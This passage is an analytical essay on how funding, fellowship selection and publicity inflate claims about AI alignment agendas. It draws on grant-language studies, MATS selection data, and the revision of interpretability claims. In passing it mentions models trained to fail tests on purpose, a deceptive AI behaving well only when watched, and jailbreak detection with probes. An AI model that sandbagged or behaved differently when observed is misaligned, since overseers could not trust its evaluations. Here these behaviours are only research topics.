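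In 1985, 72% of abstracts contained at least one of these promotional adjectives, and by 2020 97% did. Together they gained about 7,000 uses per million words, while adjectives as a whole stayed at about 104,000 per million. This is equivalent to replacing about one adjective in 15 with a promotional one. Millar and colleagues also report an average increase of 1,378%, but this is less informative because it is the mean of the percentage increases of the 130 adjectives that became more common. A word that was very rare in 1985 can easily rise by thousands of per cent. For example, "sustainable" occurred once that year and rose by 25,157%.

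Words for importance rose by 50%, while words for novelty tripled. "Important" and "major" became rarer as "critical" and "key" became more common. Some of this may be because writers now need "critical" to express what "important" used to mean. NIH also tells applicants that reviewers will score significance and innovation, so some applicants may be repeating the funder's terms. Millar and colleagues had only successful applications, so they couldn't tell whether the words helped applicants win funding.

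Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, compared funded applications with rejected ones. They counted the same 139 promotional words in 9,096 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research, and 2,439 applications to NIH from researchers at Northwestern University. After adjusting for the applicant's publications, citations and earlier grants, the amount requested and several other differences, they found that each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 1.47 times the odds of funding at Novo Nordisk and 1.51 times the odds at NIH. At Novo Nordisk, the estimated chance of funding was 14% for the 5% of applications with the fewest promotional words and 22% for the 5% with the most.

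These odds ratios sound larger than they are, because a percentage point is a big difference in this kind of writing. About 1% of the words in an average application were promotional, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. One standard deviation multiplies the odds at Novo Nordisk by:

1.47^0.4 ≈ 1.17

With 11 more promotional words, a proposal of average length (about 2,800 words) would have a 19.7% chance of funding instead of the average 17.4%.

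The raw differences are also small. Promotional words made up 0.93% of funded NIH applications and 0.89% of rejected ones. At the average length of 8,452 words, that is about 79 words compared with 75. At Novo Nordisk, the figures were 1.02% and 0.98%, a difference of about one word per proposal. If the percentages are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen funded application would have a higher percentage of promotional words than a randomly chosen rejected one only about 53% of the time.

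The comparison also doesn't show that promotional wording caused applications to be funded. Researchers with better ideas may write about them more enthusiastically, and Qiu and colleagues had no direct measure of how good the ideas were. The list also includes words that can simply describe a project, such as "international", "multidisciplinary" and "experienced", so an applicant with an experienced international team will count as more promotional just for mentioning it. The association was no weaker after allowing for the applicant's record, so promotional writers don't seem to win merely because they have stronger records. To establish cause, someone would need to give reviewers two versions of the same proposal that differ only in wording, and Qiu and colleagues suggest experiments as a next step.

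Younger applicants used more promotional words than older ones (1.2% in the youngest group, 0.8% in the oldest), and so did people who asked for more money (1.1% for the largest requests, 0.9% for the smallest). Both patterns fit the signal-jamming model, in which people with a short record or a large prize at stake have the most to gain from inflating their claims. But the age difference could also exist because younger researchers learned to write applications after these words had become common.

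### Whether the words reflect better ideas

In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) interpret promotional words more kindly, as a reflection of real innovation. Their study is not an independent check on the first, because the two teams share most of their members and both used Novo Nordisk applications from 2015 to 2022.

Each Novo Nordisk application received an innovation score based on which earlier publications it cited together, with unusual combinations scoring higher. The median score was 8, and each extra percentage point of promotional words went with a score 1.4 points higher. A difference of one standard deviation in wording therefore corresponds to about 0.6 points. The typical application was about 6 points away from the median, so promotional words predict very little about how innovative a proposal is, at least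 by this measure.

More innovative applications in the same data were not significantly more likely to get funding, which is a bigger problem for the idea that promotional applications win because they are more innovative. If reviewers don't reward innovation, promotional words can't be helping applicants by revealing it. The words could still reflect some other merit that the innovation score doesn't measure.

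Peng and colleagues found that, among funded projects, those with more promotional applications led to papers in more highly cited journals. As promotional words rose from 1% to 2% of an application, the estimated average impact factor of the journals rose from 6.9 to 8.6. But an impact factor describes the journal, and papers in the same journal vary widely in how many citations they get. Researchers who are good at persuading funders may also be good at persuading editors, which would produce the same pattern.

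They also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and used a language model to score how positive the sentences sounded. As expected, replacing all the promotional words lowered the score of about nine in ten applications to NIH and the US National Science Foundation. No reviewers read the altered versions, and some swaps changed the meaning, as when "a revolutionary innovation" became "a different innovation". When the researchers used both the positivity score and the percentage of promotional words to predict funding at Novo Nordisk, only the percentage was a significant predictor. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that promotional words work by making a proposal sound more positive.

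Promotional language is also different from overstatement, since a researcher can accurately call an idea revolutionary or exaggerate in plain words. Arb Research's line about capability evaluations, "You can't regulate without them", contains none of the 139 promotional words.

Interviews provide more direct evidence of overstatement. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) reports interviews with 50 senior academics in Britain and Australia about impact statements, the part of a grant application that describes how the research would benefit society. Britain's main research funder has since dropped them as a separate requirement. Interviewees described embellishing these statements because they thought they couldn't compete otherwise. The admissions are believable because people have little reason to confess to this if it isn't true.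 But 50 interviews can't establish how common the practice is, and the study did not test whether embellished statements won more money.

In both impact statements and theories of change, researchers predict benefits that may be years away and depend on what other people do. A physicist can treat an impact statement as a formality and exaggerate it without changing their mind about the physics, but for many alignment researchers, reducing risk is the reason for doing the work. This probably makes them less willing to write things they think are false, and more likely to believe their own exaggerations.

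### How far the evidence applies to alignment

Some alignment rounds funded a smaller share of applications than the biomedical ones, which funded 17% to 20%. AISI funded about 7%. The platform grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applications (about 6%) in a round that closed in July 2026, according to Manifund, which houses it. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

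One persuasive application can also compete for several grants. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. In its governance call, Coefficient offered to share strong proposals with more than 20 other donors if applicants agreed. Applicants therefore have more reason to word their claims persuasively than a single grant would give them.

Other differences make persuasive wording less valuable. Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, and evaluators in a small field often know whose claims to discount. A reviewer who values candour may treat "groundbreaking" as a warning sign. An applicant who understood this could sound careful by giving a probability and admitting minor weaknesses while still claiming that safety depends on the agenda, and a count of promotional words would not detect that overstatement.

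The biomedical studies are therefore weak evidence about alignment. They suggest that one style of writing might give applicants a modest advantage with one kind of reviewer, but they don't measure what a researcher gains by exaggerating the importance of an agenda. Manifund would be a good place to study this, because its proposals are public. Researchers could compare proposals that raised money with those that didn't, though they would need people to rate the strength of each claim instead of counting adjectives.

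### Applications written by AI

AI has made persuasive writing easier. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to turn a vague theory of change into a fluent one and adapt it for several funders. *Has AI killed the grant application form?*, by Parker, Scurr and colleagues, describes how AI is helping to generate an "unmanageable tide" of applications among British charities. Parker's *AI and the future of funding applications* cites a survey of the Association of Charitable Foundations in which more than half the members were already experimenting with AI tools and using them daily, while more than 40% had no plans to use AI at all. These charitable funders don't specialise in research, but writing has become easier for researchers too.

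Grantmaking.ai received 581 applications. The organisers screened out 143 and reviewers endorsed 91, but it's unclear how much AI contributed to the applications.

When more people apply for the same number of grants, the winners will overstate the value of their projects by more, even if every applicant is honest. In the earlier example, where the funder accepted the top tenth of claims, the winners overstated it by 1.24 standard deviations on average. If the funder instead accepted 33 of 581, they would overstate it by 1.42, and if the number of applications then doubled, by 1.62. The funded projects would also be better on average, provided the new applicants were as good as the old ones, which is doubtful if many applied only because AI had made it easy. Evaluators with more to read may also make larger errors.

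AI could make claims either more or less informative. In the earlier model, claims were hard to evaluate because some people could exaggerate more easily than others. If AI made everyone similarly fluent and halved this difference in ease of exaggeration, the share of the variation in claims that reflects true value would rise from 50% to 68%, even if everyone exaggerated more. If only some applicants used AI and the difference doubled, the share would fall to 34%. Applications also used to be evidence of how well applicants could think, but a good theory of change no longer shows that the applicant understands the problem if a chatbot supplied the reasoning.

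Coefficient automatically filters out Tailwind submissions that its systems identify as AI-generated, along with those unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This reduces the number of applications staff have to read, but it doesn't make the remaining claims more accurate. An applicant can still rewrite a chatbot's argument. The filter may also exclude someone who wrote every word unaided, and that person might never find out, because Coefficient doesn't expect to reply to every submission.

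BlueDot reviews samples of applicants' work, may contact a reference, and interviews selected applicants about their plans and reasoning. These are harder to generate than persuasive wording. An interviewer can ask why a cheaper method wouldn't do, and can follow up if the answer is evasive. But interviews have their own bias. In the Munich experiment, interviewers gave higher ratings to people who had become more confident through luck.

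## How hiring and training favour researchers with a strong story

Many newcomers to alignment first have to convince an evaluator when they apply for a fellowship, a few months of research with an experienced mentor. A fellowship can lead to a job at a frontier lab, where some researchers mentor later fellows. Evaluators may reward visible results, fit with an existing agenda, or a persuasive account of why the work matters. The persuasive account is the easiest of the three to improve by exaggerating.

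### Getting into a fellowship

MATS (2026), a large alignment training programme, analysed how it chose fellows for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened the applications and scored the better ones. Applicants who got through then applied to streams, each made up of one mentor or a small group of mentors with a particular research area. The streams ranked 189 applicants, and MATS made about 120 offers.

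The analysis is unsigned but evidently comes from inside MATS, since it uses private application records. It mentions "Sanyu", presumably Sanyu Rajakumar, who, according to his MATS profile, runs the application process. References to "project memory" suggest that an AI assistant did some of the work. Several written summaries contradict the tables beside them, and the tables are probably more reliable.

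Three measures separated applicants whom at least one stream ranked from the rest:

| Measure | Share ranked, lower group | Share ranked, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference ordering of AI risks | 3.8% (bottom fifth) | 15.1% (top fifth) |
| Reference from an AI safety organisation | 7.2% (none) | 19.6% (at least one) |
| Research-taste test | 12% (below expectations) | 47% (exceeded expectations) |

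The first row comes from MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, which tests several signs of "mission alignment", or working on AI safety for the right reasons. MATS calls the measure in this row a theory-of-change score, but applicants didn't have to explain how any research would reduce risk. They ranked a list of AI risks and scored up to 100 for matching a reference ranking. Someone who had thought carefully and disagreed with that ranking would get a low score. Applicants could therefore raise their scores by guessing what MATS believed, but not by making an agenda sound more important.

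The score is also a weaker predictor of ranking than the first row suggests. An applicant ranked by at least one stream outscored an applicant ranked by none about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Among final-stage applicants for empirical research, the figure was 61%.

References may work in a similar way. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* describes a reference from an AI safety organisation as an easily checked sign that someone is already in the field. Such people may have better skills, connections or both.

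MATS's optional research-taste test, in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction, may even favour cautious people. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 final-stage applicants who took it. A successful applicant to the next cohort took a similar test and thought its main purpose was to see whether people could reason well without being overconfident (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, 2026).

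MATS scores applicants partly on how well their experience fits an agenda. Research skills make up half of the total score for empirical research. MATS multiplies the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience is adjacent to the work of the chosen streams, and by 0.6 if it is distant. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, strength in maths was the best predictor of success with interpretability streams, while AI control and oversight streams put more weight on software engineering and soft skills.

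Hiring and training favour people who have already worked on a mentor's agenda. These people can benefit without exaggerating the agenda's importance, but they may sincerely overrate it, because people tend to join agendas they have overestimated.

Applicants still have to write about their ideas. The 2026 applicant wrote about 4,500 words for nine streams, was rejected by eight and joined OpenAI's. They thought their essay was the main reason they got an interview, and they recommend unusual topics, original proposals and plenty of experimental detail. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024), an applicant with five offers concluded that written answers mattered less than they had expected. Mentors mostly asked for research ideas and took an interest in two earlier projects close to the mentors' own work, but none asked why the applicant was interested in their stream.

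These two successful applicants were guessing at why mentors chose them, but both thought the persuasive part of an application was a good plan for the next experiment. An expert can judge such a plan much better than a claim that AI won't be safe without the agenda.

### What mentors value once fellows arrive

MATS mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares the average of these ratings with what was known about the fellows when they applied, such as their education, coding score and, in later cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The accompanying text states that they explained less than 25% in every cohort, but this is true only of the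 seventh.

No feature strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts. For example, people with high scores on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them any higher afterwards. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that references from AI safety organisations didn't improve the prediction for the ninth cohort once reviewers' scores were included.

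Each regression used only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of the apparent fit is probably chance. Mentors also rated only the applicants MATS accepted, so a feature that helped to exclude weak applicants could look useless in this group.

A mentor's rating of mission alignment also differs from the score in the application. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that mentors' four ratings tend to rise and fall together, with a single factor explaining 60% to 69% of their variation. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every rating, although good fellows may be better in all four respects. Either way, a high rating for mission alignment mostly means that the mentor thinks well of the fellow, and gives little indication of whether the fellow is realistic about an agenda.

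Fellows who write better research plans tend to get only slightly higher ratings from their mentors, which suggests that a strong written case for a project doesn't easily sway mentors. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares mentors' ratings with reviewers' grades for a plan that each fellow writes during the programme, and reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. Reviewers may have been looking for something different from mentors, such as a contribution to reducing AI risk, so a good case for a project could still impress mentors in conversation.

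### From fellowship to lab job

Visible results seem to matter more as fellows look for jobs. MATS's guide for applicants says that fellows present a poster to members of the AI safety community. In its retrospective on the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that publication record was an obstacle for over 60% of participants at the end of the programme. In a later survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

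Frontier labs also train their own recruits. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at the company, but it doesn't say whether those who published were more likely to be hired.

Anthropic's fellows work for four months and aim to produce a public output, such as a paper. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. A fellow can therefore succeed without making an independent case for an agenda, but may adopt the mentor's case along with the project. USC Viterbi's recruitment notice *Apply Today* (2026) lists strong Python skills as the main technical requirement, along with an interest in Anthropic's mission. Applicants do not need previous papers.

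Job advertisements also put technical ability first. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience but only some familiarity with technical AI safety in its advertisement for a *Research Engineer / Scientist*, an alignment post in London paying £260,000 to £370,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* is open to people who have not worked on safety.

Some jobs call for more conviction. OpenAI wants its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* to be enthusiastic about long-term AI safety and to agree with the company's charter. Applicants can easily profess both, but neither requires them to believe in a particular agenda. Persuasion is part of the job for OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, who has to make alignment risks concrete for stakeholders and publish influential papers "that shift safety strategy or industry practice". OpenAI therefore has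 good reason to hire someone convincing, but may find it hard to tell whether a candidate is convincing because they are right.

Together with the MATS figures, the job advertisements suggest that technical skill, results and fit count for more than grand claims, at least early in a career. But advertisements only show what employers say they want, which may not be what persuades them in an interview.

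### Why researchers with results come to define the field

A system that rewards results can still give the field a distorted idea of what matters. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) begins its argument with two hypothetical newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a form of scalable oversight. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

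A researcher's results are easy to see, but how much they improve humanity's chances is hard to measure. When hiring and training reward visible results across the field, most researchers end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are important.

The effect can be large. Suppose 100 newcomers start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. They need results to move from a fellowship to a first job, and again to move to a senior post. If 20% of those on the hard problem get results at each step, compared with 60% of those on the easy one, 4 of the first group and 36 of the second reach senior posts. Those working on the easy problem then make up 90% of the senior researchers, who choose the next recruits.

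Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems without noticing. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the central difficulty, can't see how to start on it, and returns to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AIs will solve the rest. He suspects that she usually doesn't think about the switch, because the people around her treat her work as useful. He mainly proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who he believes can make progress on the hard problems.

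Alice may still have been right to leave and Bob to stay. Suppose the hard problem offers a 1% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, and the easy one a 50% chance of cutting it by 0.1 points. The expected reduction is 0.02 points for the hard problem and 0.05 for the easy one, so Bob's work is worth two and a half times as much as Alice's. If solving the easy problem would cut the risk by only 0.01 points, Alice's work would be worth four times as much as Bob's. The career figures would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether researchers should have gathered around an easy problem from the fact that they did.

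Wentworth accepts that, under his model, the easy problems could be the right ones. He believes they aren't, but defends that view elsewhere. A critical reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth objects to is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that he is largely complaining that others don't share his taste. The reviewer also says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. Leo Gao, a commenter, points out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. A more sympathetic reviewer finds the account of flinching insightful, but thinks researchers with good taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem directly.

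Selecting for easy problems is different from selecting for inflated claims. Bob could describe his results modestly and still get the job, and he has less need to exaggerate than Alice because he has something to show. Alice could have stayed and presented her lack of progress as proof that her problem was the only one that mattered.

Some researchers may doubt the importance of an agenda where results come easily. If most of them leave the field because they can't get results in anything else, those who remain will hear little disagreement. On a hard problem, the people who persist without results may be the ones who were most confident at the start. Some agendas with the least evidence behind them could therefore have the most convinced advocates, although nobody has followed a group of newcomers to check whether this happens.

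### How a habit can spread through training

A mentor's habits can spread even if nobody sets out to copy whatever gets rewarded. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, modelled this with 100 research groups that compete to publish. Their main assumptions are:

- Groups that take less care finish studies faster but get more false positives, which are findings of effects that don't exist.
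- Journals publish positive results about new hypotheses and never publish negative ones.
- Groups that have built up the most credit for publishing are the most likely to found new groups, which copy their methods with small random changes.
- Nobody cheats or changes methods in order to publish more.

In the model, W is a group's power, the chance that it detects a true effect, and e is its effort, on a scale from 1 to 100:

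false positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W)e)

chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

The groups start with W = 0.8 and e = 75, and one new hypothesis in ten is true. At these values, a group has a false positive rate of 5% and publishes about 0.08 new findings per period, of which 36% are false. Cutting its effort to the minimum of 1 would raise its false positive rate to 67%. It would then publish 0.68 findings per period, nearly nine times as many, and 88% of them would be false.

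Careless groups therefore start more new groups, and in the simulations average effort collapsed. When Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies replications and set the penalty for each failed replication at 100 times the credit for the original finding, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Some careless groups avoided being caught by luck, and these had the highest scores and so started the most new groups.

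Smaldino and McElreath built the model as an illustration and did not fit it to a real field. They also reviewed surveys of published research in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the five decades despite complaints. The model would predict this, but low budgets or poor statistical training could also explain it. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that many scientists are rigorous, and that selection for quality or the esteem of peers can outweigh selection for quantity.

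Now suppose trainees inherit confidence in an agenda instead of careless methods. The argument still needs researchers to differ in confidence, confident ones to train more successors, and trainees to take on some of their mentors' confidence. A simple formula, which biologists use to predict the results of selective breeding, combines the last two:

change in average confidence per generation = S × T

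S is how much more confident the people who train newcomers are than the average researcher, and T is the share of this difference that trainees pick up. Average confidence rises by S × T each generation, so it doesn't change if either is zero. If S is 0.2 standard deviations and T is one half, average confidence rises by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, or by half a standard deviation over five generations if nothing counteracts it. This could happen quickly, because a generation of fellows is much shorter than a generation of professors.

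Nobody has measured S or T in alignment. S could be positive if confident researchers attract more funding and applicants, or negative if programmes prefer careful mentors. MATS says it wants to choose mentors using expert opinion on their research directions, so S would depend on the experts. T is hard to measure because fellows choose their mentors, and a fellow who shares a mentor's confidence may have had it before the training.

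Cutting corners directly produces more papers in the model, whereas confidence helps only if it persuades evaluators or keeps people working. A field could therefore become steadily more overconfident while its experiments stayed as good as before. But replication would be even less of a check on overconfidence than it is on carelessness in the model, because nobody can rerun the future without the agenda to see how much it mattered.

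### What labs can check for themselves

Employers can check a good story against the candidate's work. A frontier lab can ask candidates to write code, design an experiment or criticise a paper, and it can watch fellows work for months before hiring them. MATS mentors responded only weakly to graded plans, which suggests that people who see the work form their own opinions.

A lab can also test an agenda on its own models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* role includes putting successful techniques into model training and deployment. If a technique makes models less capable, costs too much or doesn't change their behaviour, the team will probably find out, and its managers can move people to other work. A donor-funded nonprofit may be able to keep an unhelpful agenda going for longer, because its donors don't use the results.

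But work that helps a lab doesn't always reduce the risk of catastrophe. A method that makes today's models follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, so a lab may keep using it whether or not it makes later models safer. Wentworth suspects that convenience also influences which theories labs adopt. He imagines a chief executive who consults two prominent safety thinkers, one who believes alignment is incompatible with racing to build advanced AI and another whose views could be read as allowing it. The executive adopts a version of the second thinker's theory that is even more favourable to racing.

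The training programmes have had less scrutiny. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, argues that the field is funding them without knowing whether they work, even though cheap retrospective studies are possible. Figures on publications and jobs can't show whether the programmes work, because fellows who work on overrated agendas may also publish and find jobs.

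## How fundraising and publicity raise the claims made for an agenda

Mentors and lab managers can watch a researcher at work, but most donors, journalists and potential recruits learn about an agenda from an abstract, an announcement, a news story or an appeal for money. Claims about the agenda's importance can get stronger at each step, because each writer has a reason to leave out a condition those claims depend on.

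For example, the claim made for the hypothetical test that caught 70 of 100 attempts to fail on purpose could change like this:

| Step | Claim | Condition left out | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | The test caught 70 of 100 attempts by a model trained to fail | None | |
| Abstract | The test detects models that hide their abilities | It must work on models that learned to hide them unprompted | The authors, through readers and citations |
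| Announcement | The test will guide AI regulation | Regulators must act on the warnings | The authors' employer, through reputation and recruits |
| News story | The test will make AI safer | The regulators' action must lower the risk | The news outlet, through readers |
| Donor appeal | AI won't be safe without the test | No substitute can be good enough | The organisation, through donations |

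Suppose again that each condition has a 70% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The claim in the donor appeal then has a 24% chance of being true. But a reader who assumes that the missing conditions hold would put the chance at 34% after reading the abstract, 49% after the announcement, 70% after the news story and 100% after the appeal. Each writer raises the apparent probability by a factor of only about 1.4, so each can believe they have exaggerated very little.

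### From paper to news story

*Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of psychiatry trials in which 30% of abstracts made stronger claims than the full papers did.

Stavrova and colleagues examined whether promotional abstracts get more attention. They searched 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* for the same 139 promotional words used in the grant studies, and found an average of about 1.5 per abstract. After adjusting for journal, year, field, number of authors and other differences, they found that each extra percentage point of promotional words (about two words) was associated with 9% more citations a year, 4% more mentions on Twitter and 5% more mentions online overall.

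The study calculates that two more promotional words correspond to an extra 33.6 citations for a typical paper, based on the unadjusted difference of 14%. The adjusted difference gives about 22. Neither figure shows that the words cause the extra citations, since authors may write more enthusiastically about their better results. The study includes only papers published in three very selective journals, so it can't show whether promotional wording helps a paper get published. Over the three decades, the link between promotional wording and citations weakened, while the links with views and online attention grew stronger.

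The best-known evidence on the next two steps comes from Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They took 462 press releases about health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and compared them with the original journal articles and with 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration:

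- Advice: telling readers what to do more directly than the article did.
- Cause: making a stronger causal claim from correlational data. An article might report that people who drink wine get more cancer, and the press release that wine increases the risk.
- Relevance to humans: drawing stronger conclusions about people from research on animals, cells or simulations.

| | Advice | Cause | Relevance to humans |
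|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News stories that exaggerated, if the press release did | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News stories that exaggerated, if the press release did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| Exaggerated press releases that led to news stories | 59% | 57% | 50% |
| Other press releases that led to news stories | 52% | 50% | 43% |

These figures imply that about 71% to 86% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated press release, depending on the kind of exaggeration. Universities seldom issue a press release without the scientists' approval, so Sumner and colleagues conclude that most of the responsibility must lie with the scientists.

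The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some articles may be easy to exaggerate, and journalists and press officers could have made the same mistake independently. The researchers also measured exaggeration against the journal article, without judging whether a stronger claim was scientifically justified. They therefore counted justified claims as exaggeration when the article was too cautious, and missed any exaggeration in the article itself. They think the second problem was more common.

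Exaggeration was expected to attract more coverage, but the study found no clear evidence that it did. In all three comparisons, exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to a news story. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out gains of over 20 points. Caveats didn't seem to deter journalists. Press releases with a caveat about a causal claim led to news stories 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without, though press officers may have added caveats mainly when they already expected coverage. Universities may therefore have been exaggerating for little or no extra coverage.

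Publicity about exaggeration in health press releases may have reduced it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28% of press releases about correlational research overstated the evidence for causation in 2014, and 13% did in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues' paper had received wide attention. But the samples were small, so the confidence intervals overlapped, and the fall could have had other causes.

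### What physicists admit to

Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre (2023), in *Hype in Science Communication*, held five online discussion groups with 24 quantum physicists in the United Arab Emirates about their own part in hype. The physicists mainly blamed scientists for hype, and most thought it was important for getting funding. Most also admitted to putting some into their papers.

A few were more optimistic with outsiders than with each other. One explained that physicists privately expect some promised results to take 20 years instead of five, but sound more hopeful when other people ask. Another had represented her research centre at a conference and felt unable to tell visitors that quantum computing wouldn't work, because she was in effect selling the company.

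One physicist had given up arguing with his organisation's publicists and let them hype his work, but he checked their wording so carefully that there was "not a single false sentence". Fact-checking would not catch this kind of selective emphasis. Another refused to let the marketing team hype his group's breakthrough, and the team never published the press release. Sumner and colleagues studied only press releases that universities issued, so their figures leave out cases like his. Exaggeration may therefore bring more publicity than those figures suggest, by determining which results get a press release at all.

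Older physicists tended to reject hype, while younger ones disliked it but were more willing to accept it as part of the system. This fits the signal-jamming model, since younger researchers have shorter track records. But the sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks. Latorre works at a quantum research centre in the Emirates, so some participants may have known him.

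The physicists' accounts are closer to the situation in alignment than the health studies are, because they concern promises about a field's future. A reader can check a press release against the journal article, but no article shows how much an agenda will reduce risk. Alignment researchers also often announce results themselves on blogs and forums, without a press officer or peer reviewer.

Announcements for donors can be even bolder. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research group says its work on subjects such as robustness and deception "could prove as transformative" as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers and helped make chatbots useful. The announcement offers no argument for this comparison, and the word "could" makes it hard to refute. FAR.AI also aims for three to five major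 technical breakthroughs by 2028. The funders had already committed their money, so the likely audience was future donors, partners and recruits.

### What advocates claimed for interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain an AI model's behavior by its internal workings, is alignment's best-documented case of large claims that insiders later scaled back. Researchers can see every number a neural network computes on the way to an answer, but they don't know what most of them mean.

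Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described his early hopes for the field in a September 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. When he entered the field four or five years earlier, researchers had found individual neurons in image models that responded to curves or to pictures of Donald Trump. He thought researchers might eventually understand everything important inside a model. He also saw a good chance of failure, but thought the possible benefits made it worth trying.

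Nanda has also written that he used to consider interpretability the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive AI could behave perfectly whenever people were watching, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. On this view, interpretability was crucial even if it was unlikely to succeed. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, the field generated "enormous hype" and grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

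Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the most prominent cases for the agenda in April 2025. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, wrote that recent progress made him feel "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years it would be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan for a model. Anthropic's own goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He gave three main pieces of evidence:

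- Features: researchers had used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into a large number of components, only a few of them active at once. Many of these correspond to concepts that people can understand. Anthropic found over 30 million in one of its models. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so this would be at most 3% of them.
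- Circuits: researchers had traced some of the steps by which features combine. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first activates "Texas" and then "Austin". They had found only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and expected there to be millions.
- A test: one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked others to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

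Amodei acknowledged the difficulties. He called the task Herculean, said there was a gap between theory and practical value, and thought the methods were too immature for governments to require. He also feared that AI would advance too fast for interpretability to be ready in time.

He had something to gain from readers' enthusiasm. In the essay, he advertised jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, mentioned the company's investments in interpretability start-ups, and said Anthropic would try to turn the research into a commercial advantage. Yet he also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, which would reduce that advantage. VentureBeat's *The Interpretable AI Playbook*, an article for business customers, still introduced its topic with his essay and discussed the research as part of what sets Anthropic apart from other labs.

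### How insiders revised the claims

In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results. They had tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were combined with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

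They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, a much older and simpler method. A researcher gives a probe labelled examples, and it finds a single direction in the model's activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The team thought the autoencoders might have an edge on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. They used 4,046 examples for training and 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks, for the main test:

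- Linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A detector that used one feature from an autoencoder couldn't even fit the training examples.
- A detector that used about 20 features fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. This test alone wouldn't have changed their minds, but several other groups had also reported poor results. The team still saw some use for the autoencoders, which had helped it find mistakes in its own data.

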